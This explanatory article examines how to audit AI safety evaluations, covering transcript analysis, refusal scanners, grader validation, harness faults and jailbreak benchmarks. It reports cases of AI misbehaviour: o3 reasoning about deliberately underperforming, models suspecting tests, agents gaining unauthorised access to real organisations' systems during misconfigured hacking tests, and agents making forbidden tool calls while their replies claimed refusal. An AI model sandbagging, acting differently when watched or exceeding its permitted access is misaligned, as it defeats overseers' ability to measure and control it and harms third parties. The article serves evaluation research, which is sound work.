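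None of these audits recomputed the results of a suite that only counts harmful responses. To estimate the fault rate for such suites, someone would have to choose them at random, obtain their saved outputs and publish the result of every audit, including those that found no fault.

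## Reading transcripts, and faults found in live evaluations

An auditor can recompute a score from saved outputs without reading them, but reading them can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for, such as a model that used nearly a third of its attempts to apologise.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a transcript into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are the task, the system's instructions and the available tools. The execution consists of the model's messages, its tool calls, the results and error messages it receives, and its reasoning if the developer exposes it. The outputs are the final submission and the grader's decision. In a prompt-injection test, the outputs should also include a record of whether the injection was delivered. The log needs to separate the agent's actions from the grader's,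 which the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) failed to do.

| Event | Likely effect on the score | Trace in the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses | A failed task | Apologies, and no serious attempt |
| A tool breaks | A failed task | "Command not found", denied permissions, timeouts |
| A limit cuts the run short | A failed task, or a "safe" answer | Text that stops mid-sentence, a token count equal to the limit |
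| The agent takes a shortcut | A passed task | A web search for the benchmark's answers |
| The model suspects a test | Unknown | Words such as "test" or "scenario" in its reasoning |

The first three events matter most in tests of dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, because a low score on them is reassuring. An agent that refuses or has broken tools looks as harmless as one that lacks the skill.

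### A model that refused 60,000 times

In October 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a review of 6,390 transcripts from its own hacking tests. Nine models from two unnamed developers had attempted each of 71 tasks ten times. In each task, the agent had to find a "flag", a string hidden in a computer system, and enter it with a submission tool. It could guess as often as it liked until it found the flag, filled its context window or used 2.5 million tokens. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once.

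The researchers first read failed attempts at ten tasks and noted anything odd. They then used software to compare transcript lengths, message types and the tools each model called. Finally, they searched for particular behaviours by matching fixed phrases and by having GPT-4.1 check messages one at a time.

The length of the transcripts exposed the worst problem. About 30% of the transcripts from a model labelled B4 were around 800 messages long, and 95% of B4's messages in these were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually entered the refusal in the submission tool, which treated it as a wrong guess. It called the tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The researchers also measured how often each model's messages included a tool call, as the agent software required. That check would have missed the problem, because B4's refusals were tool calls and so it scored well.

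Another model, B5, used a standard refusal phrase in 10% of its transcripts, and 31% contained a warning about the developer's usage policy. Three models called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, and UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reports two agents below 50%. The tools seem to have worked, since every model managed to call each of them and malformed calls were very rare. The three models had often given up. In 20% to 60% of their messages on ten tasks that no model solved, they declared the task impossible, asked for more information or told the user what to do.

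The review found that B4 did not try in 30% of its attempts. The model might have solved many more tasks if it had, so its pass rate was weak evidence that it lacked the skill. UK AISI reported no rerun, so the size of the effect is unknown. The institute now recommends that evaluators publish the results of such integrity checks with their scores.

Scanning 90 failed attempts with GPT-4.1 cost about £30 per behaviour. At that price, scanning all 6,390 would cost up to about £2,100 per behaviour. Counting messages costs almost nothing and was enough to find B4's refusals.

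UK AISI started with failed attempts because it was looking for hidden capability. Someone checking a safety suite with clean results should start with the runs the grader marked safe.

### Faults that came to light late

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* searched its transcripts with Docent, a tool that uses language models to find behaviours that an evaluator describes. The search revealed that test tasks had leaked into the worked examples of a τ-bench scaffold from the benchmark's official repository. The leaderboard later removed the scaffold and had to discard runs that had cost about $1,000.

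This leak would have raised scores, and the known-answer controls described earlier would not have caught it, because the grader worked. But the examples were meant for the agent's prompt, so comparing a few early prompts with the test set would probably have revealed the leak before the team had spent much money.

Docent also searched 1,634 transcripts from three other benchmarks. In roughly 40% of the failed tasks, the agent had hit an obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. The obstacles may not have caused all of these failures. The HAL team points out that an agent might have failed later anyway, and that finding out would require restarting each run from the point of failure with the problem fixed.

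Kirgis and colleagues studied τ-bench's airline tasks using transcripts from 13 models. They first looked for tasks that agents almost never passed and that more capable agents failed relatively more often, which is odd if a task measures ability. Language models then read the full transcripts and reference answers, without seeing the grader's verdict, and judged whether the agent should have passed. The researchers checked the results by hand and found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had reference answers that conflicted with the policy the agent had to follow, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

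The researchers measured how often an agent would pass a task five times out of five. Averaged across models, this was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 without errors, which implies about 1.6% on the 25 faulty tasks. Dropping tasks that agents nearly always fail raises the average whether or not those tasks are faulty, so the higher average is not by itself evidence that the benchmark was wrong. The specific errors that the researchers confirmed by hand are better evidence.

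The transcripts also showed that simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two models had similar scores. This comparison used only 13 tasks.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that even a well-made benchmark needs transcript reading, because designers cannot foresee every shortcut an agent will find. They accept that language models make mistakes when reading transcripts, but argue that spotting a particular behaviour is much easier than carrying out a long task. How much these mistakes matter depends on the purpose. When evaluators are searching for rare, dangerous actions, the paper advises them to focus on not missing any, because people can easily check the few flagged cases. The same applies to a search for missed harm in a clean suite.

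### Testing the scanner

A scanner is a program that looks for a pattern in transcripts, either with fixed rules or with a language model. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) explains how to build one. Its example is Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks on which agents had done unexpectedly badly.

1. Define the purpose. Here it was to find out whether something had made the results invalid.
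2. Put the transcripts in a database with the model, task and score for each. The researchers removed empty and incomplete runs.
3. Read a sample. Some agents had called steps "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others with different wording.
4. Narrow the question to something observable, in this case whether agents had refused.
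5. Build the scanner. A language model read each whole transcript and chose one of four labels: no refusal, a partial refusal followed by real progress, indirect avoidance, or persistent refusal.
6. Validate the scanner against human labels.
7. Use the results, for example by rerunning the tasks that agents refused.

Removing empty runs in step 2 makes sense in a study of refusals. A team looking for a broken harness should count them before removing them, because failed requests and misplaced stop sequences can produce empty runs.

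In early trials, the scanner sometimes continued the hacking task instead of grading the transcript. This stopped after the researchers clarified its role in the prompt.

To validate the scanner, a researcher labelled transcripts from several models and types of test and compared these labels with the scanner's. The scanner achieved an F1 of 0.998 for detecting refusals and chose the correct one of the four labels 99.0% of the time. These figures are best treated as an illustration because the paper's account is inconsistent. It names both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 as the scanner's model, and its 400 validation samples are more than the stated 25% of 1,247 transcripts.

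While reviewing the validation results, the researchers noticed that some agents had abandoned tasks by claiming they were unsolvable. They expanded the definition of indirect avoidance to include this and reran the scanner. A scanner can therefore agree almost perfectly with human labels even when the definition behind those labels is too narrow. The second run used the same validation set, but Kirgis and colleagues recommend testing on transcripts not used to refine the scanner, which gives a fairer estimate of its accuracy.

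Dubois and colleagues also advise reading some of the transcripts that a scanner did not flag. Suppose the scanner flags none of the 600 transcripts in the 12-family suite, and a person reads 100 of them at random and finds no harm. At 95% confidence, up to about 16 of the other 500 could still be harmful.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had too many transcripts to read by hand when it searched for cheating in its own tests. Its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three language models read each transcript. Each model receives the original score, information about the intended solution, and a list of known ways to cheat on the benchmark, with examples of what does and doesn't count and an "other" category for anything unexpected. It then gives a confidence rating from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of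 the relevant messages, so that a person can check the claim quickly.

CAISI counted a case as cheating if the average confidence was at least 5. This rule is reasonable for a published count, but it can hide something that only one reader noticed, because ratings of 10, 1 and 1 average 4. CAISI later contributed lessons from this work to the seven-step guide, according to its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

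### An open connection in a shared test environment

In July 2026 Anthropic found that a misconfiguration had left an internet connection open in its hacking tests, although the prompts told the models that they had no internet access. In a few runs, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The first known incident happened about six months before Anthropic found the fault. The security company Irregular had built the test environments, which it also used to test other developers' models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that neither company had known about the misconfiguration.

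Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI disclosed a separate incident on 21 July. It examined 141,006 runs and, within about a day of starting, found three incidents involving six runs.

One scenario affected several developers. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers had invented a company name for the target without realising that it matched a real web domain. OpenAI (2026) learned from Irregular on 29 July that its models had attacked a real site in such a test. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports a similar incident involving a Meta model. Google later confirmed cases from a test in May, according to a report that Willison (2026) quotes.

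Irregular describes all the disclosures as one underlying issue that came from a single scenario. However, Anthropic's three incidents involved three different scenarios, and a critic quoted in The Record objects that a shared cause does not make them a single incident. The shared cause matters for interpreting results because, if several developers test their models in the same supplier's environments, agreement between their results is weaker evidence than it seems, as it is when twelve test families share a harness.

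The fault was hard to find by reading transcripts. Irregular estimates that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, someone would have to read about 30,000 randomly chosen transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding an incident. The logs were also full of suspicious activity, because the models' task was to attack something.

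The open connection itself was presumably there in every run of an affected environment, so sending a single request from inside the environment to an outside address before testing began could have revealed the fault. This is a negative control for isolation, because the request should fail if the environment is isolated. Anthropic also thinks checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped, as would live monitoring and a more thorough review of the logs.

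Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts for its first review, but the search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August, while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. One contained a fourth incident, from January. Reading the original 141,006 transcripts more carefully would not have revealed it, because they did not include that run.

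Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, for Claude to review. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

The scan found all four known incidents, which served as positive controls. But four out of four is compatible with a recall as low as 47%, and the people who designed the scan already knew what those incidents looked like. The scan's results are good evidence that such incidents were rare, but they can't rule out a few more.

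### When the model suspects a test

One of the four explanations for a clean suite was evaluation awareness, meaning that the model had recognised the test. No check of the harness can rule this out, because the harness is working correctly. The prompt reaches the model, the model answers, and the grader correctly marks the answer as harmless. A planted harmful output, a model known to comply and a delivery check would all give the right results. The count of 0 out of 600 is accurate, but it may not predict what the model does outside the test.

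Evaluators can remove some of the clues. Dubois and colleagues mention that error messages in AgentHarm exposed a file path containing the word "benchmark", which researchers discovered only later. This fault in the harness is easy to repair. Other clues, such as an unusually convenient opportunity to do something harmful, are harder to remove because they are part of the scenario.

A model's suspicion sometimes appears in its reasoning. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should deliberately answer incorrectly. In another case, o3 considered underperforming but then answered honestly, so its score was the same as if it had never considered it.

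A clean result is weaker evidence if the model often suspected it was being tested. If it suspected a test in 96% of the 600 runs, for example, only 24 runs would remain without suspicion. Zero harmful responses in 24 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%.

Let $s$ be the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, $h_1$ the rate of harmful behaviour in those runs, and $h_0$ the rate in the others. The overall rate is

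$$h = s\,h_1 + (1-s)\,h_0.$$

Suppose the model never does harm when it suspects a test and does harm 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test conversations ($s = 0.96$), its overall rate of harm in testing is 0.4%, and the chance that all 600 responses are harmless is about 9%. If it suspects a test in only 5% of real conversations, its rate of harm there is 9.5%. But if the model does harm equally often whether or not it suspects a test ($h_1 = h_0$), suspicion doesn't affect the rate.

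Measuring $s$ in testing would not show how often the model suspects a test in real use, or whether that suspicion changes its behavior. A high $s$ would therefore be a good reason to doubt that a clean result will carry over to real use, but it would not be evidence that the model behaves badly there.

A model that suspects its environment is simulated could even behave worse, since an attack on a simulated company hurts nobody. In one of the Irregular incidents, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its environment was simulated, although it was real. Anthropic reran the model from points in the transcript after making it clearer that the environment was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

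A model's statements about its situation are not reliable evidence of what it believes. In July, Anthropic concluded from such statements that the models believed they were in a simulation, but in September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims. One type of monitor Anthropic tested on the transcripts missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. A model's reasoning can mislead a transcript scanner in the same way.

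Changing the clues and rerunning the model is still the most direct way to find out whether suspicion affects its behaviour, but a safe experiment has to use a simulation. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems.

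## What evaluators publish, and how to investigate a suspiciously clean result

Most of the checks described so far need saved prompts, raw outputs or counts of failed runs, and readers of a published score rarely have any of these. So the evaluator has to investigate a clean result before publishing it, and then give readers enough information to judge it.

### Fifty repositories without failure counts

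In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) audited 50 popular software repositories for training and evaluating AI agents, spanning agent harnesses, evaluation libraries, benchmarks and reinforcement learning software. They read one specific version of each to see how the code handled events such as a failed request, a crashed grader or an unreadable answer. None reported the number of failed or skipped runs beside the headline score.

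In 31 cases the software dropped failures without any visible count, in 11 it included them in the score, and in 9 it logged them, but not beside the score. The total is 51 because one repository handles failures in two ways. Popular repositories are not a random sample, but many evaluators depend on them.

Suppose 590 of the 600 runs in the 12-family suite fail and the software silently drops them. The report still gives an ASR of 0%, but the result is now based on ten runs and is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%, instead of up to 0.5%.

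Masters and colleagues also rescored saved outputs under different rules. τ-bench's usual grader compares databases, while others compare the agent's tool calls with a reference list. Changing the grader moved scores by up to 16.9 percentage points and reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, one agent submitted nothing for 50 of 500 tasks and another submitted nothing for 4. The second agent led by 15.6 points when missing submissions counted as failures, and by 13.3 points when they were excluded. Scores on simpler tests were much more stable, moving by a point or less on HumanEval (short programs) and GPQA (multiple-choice science questions).

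A reanalysis of saved runs from GAP, a benchmark that gives harmful requests to agents with tools, found 4,855 runs in which the agent's written reply was safe. In 1,002 of those (20.6%), the agent also made a forbidden tool call. In 997 of the 1,002, the reply explicitly refused the request that the agent was acting on. A grader that reads only the reply would mark all 1,002 runs as safe.

Masters and colleagues propose that evaluators publish a "rollout card" containing the record of every run, the scoring rule, and a list of what the score left out. They acknowledge that the card doesn't prevent selective reporting, but it does let an outsider count the missing runs.

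### Pitfalls in 72 security papers

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) looked for nine common pitfalls in research on language models and security. A keyword search of eight leading security and software engineering conferences from 2023 and 2024 found more than 1,000 candidate papers, and 72 met the selection criteria. Two reviewers read each paper independently and then discussed their disagreements.

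Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls present. Five pitfalls each appeared in more than 20% of papers:

- data leakage, where a model may have seen the test data in training
- context truncation, where software cuts an input that is too long
- prompt sensitivity, where small changes in wording change the result
- the surrogate fallacy, where researchers test one model and draw conclusions about another
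- model ambiguity, where a paper doesn't identify the exact version it tested

Some of these labels are judgements of likelihood. For example, reviewers could mark leakage as "likely present" if the test data was online before the model's training ended.

Truncation and model ambiguity matter most for a clean safety result. Truncation can remove the harmful part of a prompt. In a case study, Evertz and colleagues found that about 49% of vulnerable functions were longer than 512 tokens, a common limit. They also found that a model's resistance to jailbreaks can change between versions with the same name. None of the nine pitfalls concerns missing positive controls or uncounted failed runs, so it remains unknown how often papers have those problems.

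### Current guidance

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of eight open models by MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. The test sends each model 264 harmful requests, first as plain requests to set a baseline and then inside one or more jailbreaks. Across all models, 11.1% of responses to plain requests were unsafe, compared with 18.7% of responses to jailbreaks.

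If a transformation produces an invalid or incomplete attack prompt, the benchmark team replaces it with a prompt from another attack of the same type. The team also left one attack out of the results because validation exposed a limitation in the grader.

To validate the grader, nine reviewers labelled 40 responses to attacks, and a single reviewer labelled another 819. The grader missed 16.4% of the harmful responses and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the benchmark's absolute rates as precise, but these error rates are also inconsistent with the benchmark's results. A grader that flags 37.9% of safe responses should report at least that much harm even for perfectly safe models, yet it reported only 18.7% under attack. On plain requests about violent crime, it flagged 3 of 192 responses. The recall correction described earlier would give negative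 rates throughout.

The error rates from the labelled sample evidently don't apply to the whole benchmark. The sample probably had a smaller share of plain refusals, which are easy to grade. The grader's recall of 83.6% may not apply either.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) points out that calling a model safer than its predecessor means only that it scored better on tests someone built. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that the company puts three steps first: define what the test should measure, validate AI graders against human judgement, and report statistical uncertainty. These steps are sensible but would not expose a harness that loses the attack text, because human experts would agree with the grader that the replies were harmless, and the confidence interval would be narrow.

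Anthropic's advice to measure refusals of harmless requests as well is more useful here, because a broken harness would do badly on that part of the test. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks grant applicants to do the same.

Liu mentions a recent survey, by the group behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, that lists harnesses and automated graders among the things evaluators must now scrutinise, but adds that people rarely recompute a leaderboard's scores after publication.

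Three of the eight models MLCommons tested, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may have failed to understand the disguised requests, which would make the test weak. The grader may have failed to understand disguised answers, which would be a fault in the measurement. Or the models may have recognised the attacks, which would be a form of robustness. The published results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and neither is a score of 0 out of 600 in another evaluation.

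### Diagnosing 0 out of 600

The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most effort. An evaluator can stop as soon as one of them reveals a fault, repair it, and start again. Establishing robustness requires running all of them, because each check leaves some faults untested.

| Check | Points to a fault | Fits robustness | Points to a weak test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count invalid and empty outputs | Many empty, cut-off or ungraded runs | Nearly all runs valid | Cannot tell |
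| Read outputs from every family | Replies that ignore the request, or harmful replies marked safe | Refusals that refer to the specific request | Harmless requests, or disguises the model cannot decode |
| Run the planted controls | A wrong verdict | All verdicts correct | Cannot tell |
| Confirm delivery | Attack text missing or incomplete | Complete text in every input | Cannot tell |
| Run a model known to comply, and an ordinary one | Too few harmful verdicts for the compliant model | The expected number, and the attacks work on the ordinary model | The expected number, but the attacks do not work on the ordinary model |
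| Replace the grader on stored outputs | New flags that a person confirms as harmful | No confirmed harm | Cannot tell |
| Rerun items in an independent harness | Harm on items that were clean before | Zero again | Zero again |

One query is enough to count the runs, and it should group them by length, by the reason generation stopped, and by whether the grader returned a verdict. Runs blocked by a provider's safety filter need their own category.

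Five outputs from each of the 12 families make 60, which one person can read in an hour or two. The reader needs the saved prompt beside each output, because a polite refusal looks the same whether the model refused the attack or something else. Five outputs are enough to find a fault that affects a whole family, but they would miss a fault that affects a fifth of the family's runs about a third of the time.

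The planted controls are the fixed texts from the minimum set described earlier. Estimating the grader's recall takes about 50 harmful examples, some of which should begin with an apology or bury the harmful part among warnings.

To confirm that the model received the full attack text, the evaluator searches the saved model input for both its beginning and its end, since truncation usually removes one of them. In agent tests, the evaluator should also set aside runs in which the agent never opened the poisoned file.

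The next check uses two models, including one known to comply, which is used to test the harness. If that model complies 80% of the time, the harness should flag about 48 of its 60 responses. A count of 40 or fewer would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The 80% figure has to come from reading the model's answers by hand, because an estimate from the same harness would contain the same fault.

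A model without safety training also complies with plain requests, so testing attacks on it doesn't measure their strength. The evaluator needs an ordinary, moderately robust model and MLCommons's paired design to measure that. If the attacks produce no more harm than the plain requests, they are probably weak.

The replacement grader should also read tool calls if the original read only text, because of results like those from GAP.

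Running the test items in an independent harness takes the most work of any check, because someone has to adapt them to different software. The second harness should have its own templates, connection code and grader, or it may share the fault. Suppose the model gives harmful answers to 0 of 60 items in the original harness and 6 of the same 60 in the second. Chance alone would put all six in the second harness only about 1% of the time. But the disagreement does not show which harness is wrong. Masters and colleagues cite a case in which the same model, LLaMA-65B, scored 63.7 on a knowledge test under one team's code and 48.8 under another's, because the two used different prompts and rules for extracting answers.

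### An ending with a fault

Suppose the count finds nothing wrong. All 600 outputs contain text and have a verdict. But the reader then notices that in eight of the twelve families, the model agrees to play a character or follow a set of rules and asks what the user would like. In the other four, it refuses specific requests.

The planted controls all return the right verdicts because they are fixed texts that bypass the prompt template. The delivery check finds the beginning of the attack text in all 600 inputs but the end in only 200. The other 400 inputs are all exactly 512 tokens long because an old setting cuts off longer prompts. The attacks in those eight families put the harmful request after a long introduction.

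The result of 0 out of 600 was therefore only 0 out of 200, across four families. The upper limit on the true rate for those four families is about 1.5%. The suite provided no evidence about the other eight families.

The evaluator removes the limit and reruns everything. This time the model gives 34 harmful responses, all in the eight families that had lost their requests. That is 8.5% of the responses in those families and 5.7% overall. The evaluator then has to repeat the checks from the beginning, since the first fault may have hidden another. Every other model tested with the old setting also needs to be retested, including those whose scores looked normal.

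### An ending with a genuine zero

Now suppose six of the 600 runs timed out and the other 594 are valid. In all 60 outputs that the evaluator reads, the model refuses or safely redirects the specific request. The grader flags 46 of 50 planted harmful outputs and none of 50 benign ones, and it marks empty outputs and error messages as invalid. The complete attack text appears in the inputs of all 594 valid runs.

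The model known to comply gives 47 harmful responses to 60 prompts, close to the expected 48. An ordinary older model gives 4 harmful responses to 60 plain requests and 19 when the same requests come with attacks, so the attacks have some effect. A new grader flags five of the stored outputs, but a person finds that all five explain how to recognise a scam or avoid a danger. Rerunning 60 items in an independent harness again produces no harmful responses.

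The zero is probably genuine. It still has an upper limit, which has to allow for uncertainty about both the model and the grader. With 46 of 50 planted outputs flagged, the grader's recall could be as low as 81%. For $V$ valid runs without a flagged response, and a lower limit $r_{\min}$ on recall,

$$\theta_{\max} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.025}{V\,r_{\min}} = \frac{3.69}{594 \times 0.81} \approx 0.8\%.$$

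The 3.69 replaces the 3 in the rule of three because each of the two limits is set at 97.5% confidence, so both hold together with at least 95%. The calculation assumes that the planted outputs resemble what the model would write if it complied. The six timeouts add a separate uncertainty. If all six timed-out responses were harmful, the rate would be 1%, so those prompts are worth rerunning.

A genuine zero also applies only to attacks like those in the suite, and the model may have recognised the test, but recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's score. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reasoned about how they were being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models.

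### A reporting line for a clean result

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, argues that people should read AI safety evaluations as critically as any other scientific experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and what claims that supports. A bare "ASR: 0%" answers neither question. For the genuine zero above, an evaluator could instead write:

> The grader flagged no harmful responses in 594 valid runs out of 600. We excluded the other 6 runs because they timed out, and graded all the valid ones. We confirmed that all 594 inputs contained the complete attack text. In a test of the grader, it flagged 46 of 50 planted harmful outputs and 0 of 50 benign ones, and it marked empty outputs and errors as invalid. A model known to comply gave 47 harmful responses out of 60, and we expected about 48. The upper 95% limit on the rate of harmful responses to attacks of this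 kind is 0.8%, excluding timeouts.

The exact versions of the model, harness and grader belong next to the reported result. This takes more space than a percentage alone, but it would have exposed most of the faults in the earlier sections. In the truncation example, an honest evaluator could have confirmed that the complete attack text was present in only 200 of the inputs.

The upper limit also shows when a sample is too small. MLCommons gives its top grade to a system if no more than 0.1% of its responses are violations. One violation in the 264 plain requests is a rate of 0.4%, so a system needs zero violations to get the top grade. But even with a perfect grader, zero violations in 264 requests is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.1%, about ten times the threshold.

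### Cost, faulty checks and selective checking

For a suite of single prompts, the first four checks take perhaps a day and hardly any computing, and the two extra models need only 180 more responses. Liu's audit of two leaderboards took a few days. Long agent tasks are more expensive, and a compliant model with tools can do damage. Ryan reports Anthropic's warning that models tested without their usual safeguards may probe beyond the test environment, so the compliant-model control needs an isolated environment.

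Whether the checks are worth running depends on how much harm a false clean result would do. In the earlier calculation, the probability of a fault after 12 clean families was 33%, or 9% for someone who began with more trust in the pipeline. If the checks catch 90% of faults, they are worth running when the effort is less than about 30% of the harm from publishing a false result in the first case, or 8% in the second. Anthropic uses safety evaluations to decide whether a model is ready to deploy and with which safeguards, so that harm can be very large. For an exploratory test that nobody will act on, counting the invalid runs and reading a few outputs may be enough.

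The checks can also be faulty. If each of the seven raises a false alarm 5% of the time, independently of the others, a working pipeline will fail at least one of them about 30% of the time. When a check fails, the evaluator should therefore find the specific defect before discarding the result. Missed faults are worse than false alarms because nobody investigates them. Evaluators can learn which faults the checks detect by deliberately breaking a copy of the harness. A stub of a few lines is much easier to inspect than the harness it tests, so the checks don't require an endless series of further checks.

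The objection about selective checking is more serious. Suppose that out of 100 evaluations, ten have a fault that hides harm and ten have one that shows harm that isn't there. A team that investigates only suspiciously clean results will repair the first ten and publish the other ten, so all its remaining errors will make models look worse than they are. A company that investigates only embarrassing results will have the opposite bias, yet both can truthfully say that they corrected every fault they found.

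The remedy is to choose the controls before anyone sees the results. The evaluator writes down which controls to run, the outcome each must produce, how many misses are acceptable, and what happens after a failure. The same list applies to every model, whether or not the evaluator likes its score. The harness can enforce this by withholding the score until the controls have passed.

A surprising result can justify further investigation, as long as the evaluator reports that the extra checks were unplanned and applies any repair to every model. MLCommons had a rule against testing models that had helped to build the attacks. After running the benchmark, the team found that one attack had used a version of Qwen 2.5 7B, which was also one of the eight models under test. Maple and colleagues kept the model in the results, disclosed that the attacks' measured effect on it might be too large, and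 calculated that dropping the attack would not change the model's grade. For the next version, the team will compare the list of models used to build the attacks with the list of models under test before running anything.
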